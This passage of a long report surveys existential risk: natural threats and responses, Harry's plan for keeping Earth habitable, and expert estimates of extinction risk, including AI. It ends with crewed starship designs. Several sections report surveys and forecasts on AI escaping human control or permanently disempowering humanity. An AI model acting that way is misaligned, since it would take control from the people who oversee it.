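The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide. It threw up enough dust, soot and sulphur to darken the sky for months or years, so plants died and animals starved. People with stored food and shelter might survive such an impact.

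The first step is to find the asteroids. Astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre wide, and none of these is on course to hit Earth in the next century. By late 2025 they had found a little under half of the estimated 25,000 that are over 140 metres wide, although the US Congress had asked NASA in 2005 to find 90% of them by 2020.

Two new telescopes should find most of the rest. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, built to photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years, released its first images in June 2025. In about ten hours of early observations, it had found more than 2,000 new asteroids, including seven near-Earth objects. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will detect the heat of asteroids that are too dark or too close to the Sun for ground-based telescopes to see easily. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade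 was ready but that the spacecraft was still in development. The agency has committed to launching it by June 2028.

The second step is to change an asteroid's course. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed DART, a spacecraft weighing more than half a tonne, into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, well over the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Rock thrown backwards by the crash added to the push, and the asteroid's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second.

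A change that small is enough to make an asteroid miss Earth if it is made early. Over 75 years, it would move the asteroid by about the radius of Earth if the asteroid travelled in a straight line. In an orbit around the Sun, the shift builds up about three times faster, so 25 years might be enough. But a 1-kilometre asteroid has roughly 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take a far heavier spacecraft, many spacecraft or a nuclear explosion. Someone with the same skills could also aim an asteroid at an enemy.

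Comets from the outer solar system are harder to deal with than asteroids. Some take thousands or millions of years to orbit the Sun, so no survey can list them all, and astronomers might first see one only a year or two before it arrived. Defence would require interceptors ready to launch, or else enough food and shelter for some people to survive the impact. Large comets hit Earth much less often than asteroids do.

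### Supervolcanoes, exploding stars and passing stars

The largest explosive eruptions throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Estimates of the average interval between them range from about 17,000 years to several hundred thousand. Sulphur from such an eruption forms a haze that can cool the world for several years. No one knows how to stop such an eruption safely, but people could prepare with food reserves, hardy crops and foods that need no sunlight. Humans have survived at least two, Toba in Indonesia and Taupō in New Zealand.

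Flood basalts, outpourings of lava that continue on and off for hundreds of thousands of years, are much rarer and more dangerous. The one in Siberia 252 million years ago probably caused the worst extinction in the fossil record. Its gases heated the climate and acidified the oceans. A technological society would have a long time to respond and could grow food indoors or remove some of the gas from the air.

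A supernova within about 30 light years could destroy much of the ozone layer, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. That probably happens no more than once in several hundred million years, and no star that close looks ready to explode soon. A gamma-ray burst, a narrow beam of radiation from certain stellar explosions or collisions, could do similar damage from thousands of light years away. The atmosphere would block most of the incoming radiation, and the ozone would largely recover within about ten years. In the meantime, people would need to protect themselves and their crops from ultraviolet light.

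Another star could also pass close to the Sun. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, gives a 1% chance per billion years that one will come within 100 times the Earth–Sun distance, which could disturb the planets' orbits. A star passing about a hundred times farther away would only send more comets inwards. The star Gliese 710 should pass at roughly that distance in 1.3 million years.

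### The brightening Sun

The Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium. As helium builds up, the core contracts and grows hotter, and the remaining hydrogen burns faster. The Sun therefore brightens by about 10% every billion years. This brightening will make Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun's core runs out of hydrogen in about five billion years.

Plants may run out of carbon dioxide before the heat kills them. Warmer, wetter conditions speed up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Most plants need at least about 150 ppm to grow, though some, including maize, need only about 10 ppm. In older calculations, the last land plants starve in a little under a billion years. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, carbon dioxide will fall more slowly, and some plants could last 1.6 to 1.9 billion years before the heat kills them. Kaufhold and colleagues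 warn that the strength of this response remains poorly known, and it affects these estimates more than it affects the date of the next ice age.

Plants and other photosynthesising organisms also maintain the oxygen in the air. In models of the atmosphere, oxygen stays plentiful for about another 1.1 billion years, then falls rapidly. That date fits the older estimate for plants better than the newer one. The oceans will probably disappear one to two billion years from now, after water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to split it and the hydrogen escapes into space.

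A sunshade could postpone the effects of the Sun's brightening. To offset a 10% brighter Sun, people could put a shade about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, near the point where it would naturally keep pace with the planet. It would need to block about a tenth of the sunlight, which would take around 15 million square kilometres of material, a little less than the area of Russia. No one could build this today, but people would have hundreds of millions of years to learn how, and they could add to it gradually.

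### Staying on Earth after the Sun dies

In a July paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, Harry proposes that humanity could keep Earth habitable indefinitely instead of moving to another star. He argues that planets like Earth may be rare and that carrying a large population to one may be impossible.

His central proposal is to replace the Sun. A sunshade would block all of its light, and fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere would power lasers to supply Earth with artificial sunlight. The giant planets contain enough hydrogen and helium to do this for 9.1 quadrillion years, about a million times as long as the Sun will shine. Gas collected from interstellar space could extend that time.

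Earth would also have to move, because the ageing Sun will swell into a red giant and might swallow it. An earlier plan would send a large icy object past Earth every 6,000 years, pulling the planet slightly outwards each time. One mistake could cause an impact that killed everything except bacteria. Harry prefers a stream of oxygen from Jupiter, which would do little harm if it hit the atmosphere. Over 100 million years, the stream would have to carry nearly a third of Earth's mass. He puts the flow at 120,000 tonnes per second, but his totals work out to about ten times as much.

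Other proposals deal with slower problems. Small amounts of antimatter sunk to the edge of Earth's core would replace the internal heat that moves the continents. Water from Jupiter would make up for the water Earth loses to space. A jet of hydrogen fired past the Sun would pull the solar system out of the way of an approaching star.

Harry estimates that moving ten billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 10^31 joules. Staying and running an artificial sun for ten billion years would take about 5,000 times as much. He still considers staying easier, because a fleet would need its energy in short bursts, while the artificial sun would need a steady supply that he expects humanity could produce by about 2400. He also thinks that separated civilisations might eventually attack each other, and that this danger outweighs the protection of spreading out.

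The comparison is fair only if everyone has to leave, and a small group would be enough for humanity to survive. At Harry's figure of about 1,000 tonnes of ship per person, sending 10,000 people would take 10^25 joules, which is less than the artificial sun would use in two years. His plan has a much stronger case if the goal is to preserve Earth's people and wildlife where they are.

Its engineering is also very speculative. The reactors would have to fuse ordinary helium, which is far harder than fusing the fuels used in today's experiments. Stars do it only in extremely dense cores. When the Sun became a red giant, the shade would have to be about 700,000 kilometres wide, and its failure would kill life on Earth within hours. Harry suggests keeping a spare on the Moon. He also accepts that the scheme depends on a near-zero chance of self-destruction each year. For a 50% chance of lasting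 9.1 quadrillion years, the extinction rate would have to be below about one in 13 quadrillion per year.

### Whether any earlier threat requires leaving

The table lists the least response that would probably keep humanity alive. Protecting everybody, or preserving modern civilisation, could take much more.

| Threat | Timescale | Least sufficient response |
|---|---|---|
| Ice age | Next one roughly 10,000 to 170,000 years away, depending on the forecast and emissions | None beyond what foragers had; a little extra carbon dioxide to protect farming |
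| Supervolcano | Every 17,000 to several hundred thousand years | Food reserves and foods that need no sunlight |
| Asteroid over 1 kilometre | Every 500,000 years | Telescopes and spacecraft to deflect it |
| Large comet | Rarer than large asteroids | Interceptors ready to launch, or shelters with food |
| Flood basalt | Tens of millions of years | Indoor farming and control of greenhouse gases |
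| Nearby stellar explosion | Hundreds of millions of years | Protection from ultraviolet light for about ten years |
| Very close passing star | 1% chance per billion years | Self-sufficient habitats within the solar system |
| Brightening Sun | One to two billion years | A sunshade, or habitats farther from the Sun |
| Red giant Sun | Five to eight billion years | A wider orbit for Earth, or habitats in the outer solar system |

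No known natural threat before the Sun's brightening requires people to leave the solar system. Most don't require them to leave Earth, though a colony on Mars or in orbit would be useful insurance against a large comet that arrived with little warning. Settling a nearby star might not help against a gamma-ray burst, because a beam from thousands of light years away could be wide enough to hit both systems.

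The closest thing to an exception is a passing star that throws Earth out of its orbit. Even then, people in habitats with their own source of power could stay near the Sun or travel with the displaced planet. Astronomers can already predict close approaches more than a million years ahead, so there would be plenty of time to build the habitats. Even if leaving were the only escape, the chance of needing it before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable would be only 1% or 2%.

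## What experts estimate about human-made risk

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. The calculation that put natural extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 per year can only put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons below about 1 in 35 per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 6% chance of lasting a century, so the limit is useless in practice. Nobody has built advanced AI, so there is no record from which to calculate a limit.

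The chance that nuclear war causes extinction is the chance of a large war, times the chance that it kills nearly everyone, times the chance that the survivors then die out. Historians can help estimate the first by counting crises and false alarms, and climate scientists can help estimate the second by simulating the smoke from burning cities. One team estimates that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether the survivors would die out, so every estimate of extinction depends on judgement.

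### Toby Ord's table

The best-known judgements come from Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 study of humanity's survival record. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Natural hazard | Chance | Human-made hazard | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
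| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 |
| | | Other human-made hazards | 1 in 50 |
| | | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| | | Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| | | Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| | | "Naturally" arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural hazards** | **1 in 10,000** | **All human-made hazards** | **1 in 6** |

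Ord counts ordinary pandemics as human-made because farming, cities and travel affect how diseases arise and spread.

Toby Ord bases his estimate of total natural risk on how long humanity has survived, as he explains in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). His estimate is slightly below the strictest upper limit based on past survival, which is 1 in 8,700 per century.

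The human-made total has no such support, and AI accounts for more than half of it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude, and adds that readers might anchor on them too strongly. The estimates also reflect his expectation that people will respond to the dangers, and would have been higher if he had assumed that people would carry on as before.

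Some other specialists have reached similar figures, and others much lower ones. In a 2008 survey, researchers of global catastrophes put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. But in a 2017 analysis of biological weapons, Ord's colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors called the chance that an engineered disease would kill everyone extremely low, though not zero. Part of the gap may exist because Ord also counts a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

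In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, because the worst emissions paths had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He gave only the direction of these changes and did not update his table of estimates. The same year, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Few people had discussed this danger in 2020, so it is a good example of the risks Ord's "unforeseen" category was meant to cover.

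### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to collect judgements more systematically. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future.

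Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read the forecasts and arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for writing persuasive arguments and predicting what others would say.

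*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed proportionally more on extinction than on catastrophe. They differed even more on AI, which the median expert gave a 3% chance of causing extinction and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates for AI ranged from one in a million or less to 37%.

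Discussion did not bring the groups together as the organisers had hoped, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The institute later had 22 people with opposing views on AI work together to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups had spent weeks on each other's arguments, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain much of the gap.

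By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, all of them shorter-term. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened, which might have shown which group to trust. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the progress that occurred.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
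|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the experts' record is not evidence that they were right about extinction. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. The correlations between participants' accuracy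 and their views of long-term risk were all close to zero.

The errors about AI still weaken one argument for the low estimates. Anyone who thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction this century because advanced AI was a long way off should now be less confident. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and the experts gave 9%. But faster progress does not weaken another argument for the low estimates, that extinction is very hard to cause, even for a capable and hostile machine.

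### Surveys of AI researchers

A tournament can include only a few dozen AI specialists, so other researchers have surveyed the field more broadly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

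The exact wording matters. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the organisers, who had also run the survey in 2016 and 2022, assigned each respondent at random to one of three versions of the main question:

- the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome;
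- the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

The median was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific mechanism apparently made the outcome seem more likely. Oddly, a 100-year limit did not change the median.

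The median also doesn't show that some respondents gave much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes a mean of 16.2% for the first version, which 1,321 people answered. That is more than three times the median. The median is the better measure of what a typical researcher thinks, but a forecaster who considers each respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean.

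All of these figures cover more than extinction, so the survey measures something closer to existential risk than to the extinction rate. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking of a world where people survive but permanently lose power to machines, and several wrote comments suggesting they were.

Critics also doubt that the respondents were typical, since only 15% of the researchers invited took part. The organisers have a fairly strong answer to the charge that worried people inflated the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, who says the survey's framing promotes the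 idea of extinction. The organisers' answer does not address this objection, which would apply to anyone who read the question. Someone who has never considered a danger may also pick 5% because it sounds small.

The tournament's organisers found some evidence for that worry. They gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody appears to have replicated this result. It also points out that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates, although careful thought should have corrected a misplaced decimal point.

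A different question can also give a different impression of the field. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk is not the researchers' main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

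Experts may also disagree because they know different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments might make people more worried, or worried people might be more likely to seek them out. The second effect can be strong. Before a Harvard debate on AI risk began, the average attendee put the risk at about 50%, roughly three times the researchers' mean on a very similar question.

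### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That is close to the median expert's view in 2022, even though AI has advanced much faster than either group in the tournament expected. The same paper gives the AI scientist Yann LeCun's estimate, at the low extreme, as less than 0.01%.

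Some people inside the AI industry give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said the chance of human extinction within the next decade was above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his estimate alongside 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner whose work underlies modern AI, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, which brought AI risk to wide public attention, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. In October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing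 Humanity* (2026).

These people know the technology well, but their opinions are not a random sample. People who fear AI are more likely to work on making it safe, and journalists are more likely to report an alarming number. Axios adds that people in AI labs may give a 10% estimate to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes the sceptical case in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which he wrote after AI had begun solving famous open problems in his field. He argues that existing systems improve only towards goals that people set for them, and that improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from a machine continually redesigning itself. If he is right, a sudden runaway of machine intelligence is unlikely. But his argument does not cover disasters that require no self-improvement,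 such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon.

Other recent surveys measure attitudes more than probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AI with roughly human-level general ability within a few years, and a sizeable minority feared that people would lose control of it. These answers show that concern has spread well beyond specialists in existential risk, but they cannot establish whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 30%.

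### Natural and human-made risk per century

These estimates must cover the same length of time to be compared with natural risk. Ord's already cover a century, but the tournament's forecasts covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the risk is constant, the superforecasters' 1% becomes 1.3% per century and the experts' 6% becomes 7.6%.

Hubinger's estimate is harder to convert into a figure for the century because he did not say what he expects after the first decade. If a 10% risk recurred every decade, the chance of extinction over a century would be 65%. But if the danger lies mainly in the first construction of advanced AI, the chance might be little more than 10%.

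The table shows how many times greater human-made risk would be than natural risk. The first number in each range uses a high figure for natural risk, the survival ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 1 in 870 per century. The second uses a low figure, Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century.

| Source of the human-made estimate | Risk per century | Ratio to natural risk | Ratio if the estimate is 10 times too high | Ratio if it is 100 times too high |
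|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 1.3% | 11 to 130 | 1.1 to 13 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| Median domain expert | 7.6% | 66 to 760 | 6.6 to 76 | 0.7 to 7.6 |
| Ord | 17% | 145 to 1,700 | 15 to 170 | 1.5 to 17 |

The tournament figures include natural extinction, but removing it would change the ratios only slightly.

These ratios are less exact than they look. The estimates of natural risk draw on a long record, although one is an upper limit and the other is Ord's reading of the evidence. The estimates of human-made risk are opinions, so the ratios are as uncertain as those opinions. Ord's ratio of 1,700 mostly reflects how worried he is about AI and engineered disease. A ratio of road deaths to lightning deaths is more reliable because it compares two counts.

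The ranking of human-made risk above natural risk is more reliable than the ratios between them. If all the human-made estimates are ten times too high, human-made risk is still larger in every comparison, though only slightly when the superforecasters' estimate is set against the high figure for natural risk. If they are a hundred times too high, the order depends on which estimates one believes.

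Human-made risk ranks above natural risk even for someone who strongly doubts Ord's estimate. A sceptic who gives his one-in-six figure a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no human-made risk, would still estimate that risk at about 1 in 600 per century, which is higher than either natural figure. To get down to Ord's natural figure, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the human-made risk was zero, and few people could justify that much confidence about technology that does not yet exist.

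In Ord's estimates, human-made risk ranks above natural risk even without AI, since his other human-made hazards add up to about 9% per century. His estimate for nuclear war alone is ten times his total for natural hazards, though it is slightly below the survival ceiling. The "1 in X" experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt the ranking. If ordinary ways of asking about extinction inflate the answers by a factor of nearly a million, human-made risk could be far smaller than natural risk, and none of the surveys would show it.

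On Ord's figures, natural hazards would take about 180,000 years to produce the one-in-six risk that he expects from human activity in a single century. A settlement programme that raised human-made risk by one percentage point would cancel the benefit of removing all natural risk for the next 10,000 years.

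## Design studies and trials for ships with human crews

If people could settle another star system without advanced AI, humanity could outlive the Sun without taking on the risk that Ord rates highest. Engineers have designed crewed starships on paper since at least the 1970s, and other researchers have tested some of the parts on Earth or in orbit.

### Energy and travel time

Take a ship of 100,000 tonnes, roughly the mass of a large aircraft carrier, moving at 1% of the speed of light, or 3,000 kilometres per second. Its kinetic energy is

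½mv² = ½ × 10^8 kg × (3 × 10^6 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^20 joules

The ship would need about three-quarters of the world's energy supply for 2025, which exceeded 6 × 10^20 joules according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. *HERITAGE* (2017), a study of crews that live and die on the way, puts the trip at 423 years.

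Going faster takes much more energy because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. At 10% of light speed the trip would take 42 years, but the ship would need 100 times as much energy, or 75 years of world supply. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) treats kinetic energy as the minimum energy required. A better engine can bring the total closer to that minimum by wasting less, but never below it.

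Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, told Beckstead, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, that he saw no insurmountable obstacle to settling other stars. He expected energy use to keep growing as it has for centuries. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, world energy supply would be 29 times larger in 200 years, and the ship's kinetic energy would equal about nine days of that supply. Growth may not continue for two more centuries, but supplying the energy would require more wealth rather than new physics.

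The moving ship would have about as much energy as a 1-kilometre asteroid striking Earth, enough to ruin harvests worldwide. Anyone able to launch such a ship could also use it as a weapon, with or without AI.

### Why rockets need more

A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass until it uses it. The rocket equation gives the cost:

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

Here m₀ is the ship's mass with full tanks, m₁ is its mass with empty tanks, Δv is the total change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Settlers also have to stop, and *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) explains that braking doubles Δv and therefore squares the mass ratio.

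Chemical rockets are too slow for interstellar travel. According to *The Economics of Interstellar Flight* (2021), even if the whole mass of the universe were turned into chemical rocket fuel to push a single proton, the proton would reach only about 0.1% of light speed. Nuclear reactions release roughly a million times as much energy per kilogram, so their exhaust can be much faster.

| Engine | Exhaust speed | Mass ratio to reach 1% of light speed and stop | Mass ratio to reach 10% and stop |
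|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4 km/s | More than 10^600 | Meaningless |
| Fission, ideal | 4% of light speed | 1.6 | 150 |
| Fusion, as in Project Daedalus | 3.3% | 1.8 | 430 |
| Fusion, ideal | 12.5% | 1.2 | 5 |

The ideal figures come from *Is Interstellar travel to an exoplanet Possible?* (2013), which concludes that neither fission nor fusion is promising. It bases this on a return journey at 10% to 30% of light speed, which requires a mass ratio of about 15,000 or more. Settlers do not need to return, and at 1% of light speed the same engines would burn less than the ship's own mass in fuel.

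With the Daedalus exhaust, the 100,000-tonne ship would need about 83,000 tonnes of fuel. The exhaust would carry at least 4.1 × 10^21 joules, nine times the ship's kinetic energy and nearly seven years of world energy supply. A sail that used electric or magnetic fields to drag against the thin gas between the stars could brake the ship instead, reducing the fuel to 35,000 tonnes and the energy to about three years of supply.

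### Fission, fusion and beamed light

Fission is the most familiar nuclear option. Project Orion, an American study that began in the 1950s, would have set off nuclear bombs behind a ship and caught the blast on a thick metal plate. A version with thermonuclear bombs might have reached 8% to 10% of light speed, but the project lost political support in 1963 over fears of contamination. The 100,000-tonne ship would need 4.1 × 10^21 joules, or about a million one-megaton bombs even if no energy were wasted. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them much smaller. A fission-fragment rocket would use a reactor instead of bombs and let the pieces of split atoms fly straight out as exhaust.

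Fusion has no critical mass, so an engine could use very small explosions. The most detailed plan is Project Daedalus, which volunteers from the British Interplanetary Society published in 1978. *Project Icarus* (2010) describes Daedalus as a two-stage craft nearly 200 metres long, with no crew and no means of stopping. It would reach 12% of light speed and arrive at Barnard's Star, 5.9 light years away, in under 50 years. According to the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams, it would carry 50 billion fuel pellets containing 20,000 tons of deuterium and 30,000 tons of helium-3. Helium-3 is so rare on Earth that the builders would have had to extract it from the atmosphere of a planet like Jupiter. A crewed ship would be slower but much heavier, so it would need more deuterium and helium-3.

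Each Daedalus pellet would have released 170 billion joules. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion pellet than its lasers had put in. That pellet released 3.15 million joules, about one fifty-thousandth of the Daedalus figure. The facility can fire only a few times a day, while Daedalus would have fired hundreds of pellets a second for about four years.

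An engine might also fail to turn most of that energy into thrust. *Fission Thrust sail as booster for high Δv fusion based propulsion* (2014) considers an engine that is only about 30% efficient, and proposes adding a sheet coated with fissionable material to recover some of the lost speed. Les Johnson, a NASA sail specialist quoted by Centauri Dreams, thinks a crewed ship needs at least fusion and that the technology may be 100 to 200 years away. He considers antimatter ideal, but *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) points out that making antimatter takes at least as much energy as it gives back, and probably many orders of magnitude more.

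A sail leaves the engine at home. Lasers near Earth shine on a reflective sheet, and the light pushes it along, so the ship carries no fuel. Unfortunately light delivers very little push for its energy. Bringing a mirror-like sail and its cargo up to speed v takes about

E = mvc/2

where c is the speed of light. That is c/v times the kinetic energy. At 20% of light speed the penalty is only fivefold, but at 1% it is a hundredfold, and the 100,000-tonne ship would need 75 years of world energy supply. Beamed sails therefore suit tiny, fast probes much better than slow, heavy ships.

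Breakthrough Starshot tried to develop such probes. The billionaire Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million. A 100-gigawatt array of lasers would push a sail about four metres wide, weighing around a gram, to 20% of light speed in ten minutes. The probe would fly past Proxima Centauri some 20 years later. The same lasers would have to push the crewed ship for about 14,000 years to bring it to 1% of light speed.

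Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that researchers combined tens of lasers in the laboratory and made suitable sail material at millimetre scale. But the cost of laser power would have to fall from $100 per watt to between one and five cents. Starshot is on hold, and most of the pledged money apparently never arrived. Benford (2026), who led the sail team for several years, objects to this account in *Starshot is a Success Part I*. He says that the project paused in 2024 to find wider support, and estimates that its first phase cost $25 million. He still considers beamed light the only way to send probes to the stars this century, but he places the results at level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that they are concepts awaiting experiments.

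### World ships

A crewed ship travelling at 1% of light speed would be home to about 14 generations. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares the main designs, all of which use fusion.

| Design | People | Mass without fuel (tonnes) | Fuel (tonnes) | Share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzmann starship | 20,000 to 200,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 0.9% |
| Stacked rotating rings | 100,000 | 10 million | 50 million | 1% |
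| "Dry" world ship, smaller version | 250,000 | 200 billion | 820 billion | 0.5% |
| "Wet" world ship | 250,000 | 2.2 trillion | 9 trillion | 0.5% |

The masses differ so much mainly because the designers imagined different ways of life. The Enzmann ship is as crowded as a dense city, the rings resemble a suburb, and the two largest ships provide open countryside or water. In the ring design, shielding makes up more than 90% of the habitat's mass. A 100,000-tonne ship could carry 1,000 people at the ring design's 100 tonnes per person, but only 100 at Harry's figure of 1,000 tonnes.

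Hein and colleagues report a cost estimate of $10^14 for a probe like Daedalus, close to a year of today's world economic output, and about 100 times that for a world ship. If the project could take 1% of world output, the economy would be large enough sometime between 2300 and 3000, depending on growth. The builders would also need mines and factories throughout the solar system.

Hein and colleagues are as concerned about repairs as about cost. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 99.99% reliability would require replacing three parts every second, and 85% reliability would require replacing one every 20 seconds. They doubt that a crew could keep up, and conclude that a world ship needs a maintenance system based on sophisticated AI.

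The repair rates are a good reason to think that even a crewed ship needs AI, but they do not show that the AI must be able to do all human work. Three parts a second is about 260,000 a day, or two or three for each of the 100,000 people in the ring design. That would be a lot of work, but more specialized machines that find and swap standard parts could do much of it. Making the spare parts might be harder, since it requires much of the industry that a colony would need.

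In 2025 Project Hyperion, a group that studies such ships, announced the winners of a competition to design a habitat that could support 500 to 1,500 people for 250 years. Davies (2025) notes in *Project Hyperion Competition Results* that the competition focused on the ship's society and living space, with little attention to propulsion. The winning design, Chrysalis, is a cylinder 58 kilometres long that would take about 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri at 1% of light speed.

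According to Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025), the ship would accelerate at a tenth of Earth's gravity, reaching full speed in about five weeks. At that acceleration, even a 100,000-tonne ship with a Daedalus exhaust would need at least 25 times as much power as the whole world now uses. Accelerating more gently over several years would add little time to the trip, so the designers could easily drop the high acceleration.

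Under the Chrysalis plan, three or four generations would first live in sealed habitats in Antarctica, so that organisers could select people suited to the voyage and give them a strong group identity. The volunteers would spend their whole lives there so that their descendants might get a place on board. Designers of ships for human crews now tend to assume that AI will help run them. The Chrysalis team expects humans, robots and AI agents to share decisions, and the jury praised another entry for its "layered AI governance", according to Project Hyperion's *Design Competition Results 2025* (2025).

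### How many people must go

Estimates of the smallest safe crew run from 98 people to 44,000. The lowest comes from *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018), which simulates a 6,300-year voyage at the top speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. For each year, the program selects at random who dies, pairs men and women of permitted age, checks that they are fertile and not too closely related, and adds any children. The simulation includes a disaster in year 2500 that kills 30% of those on board.

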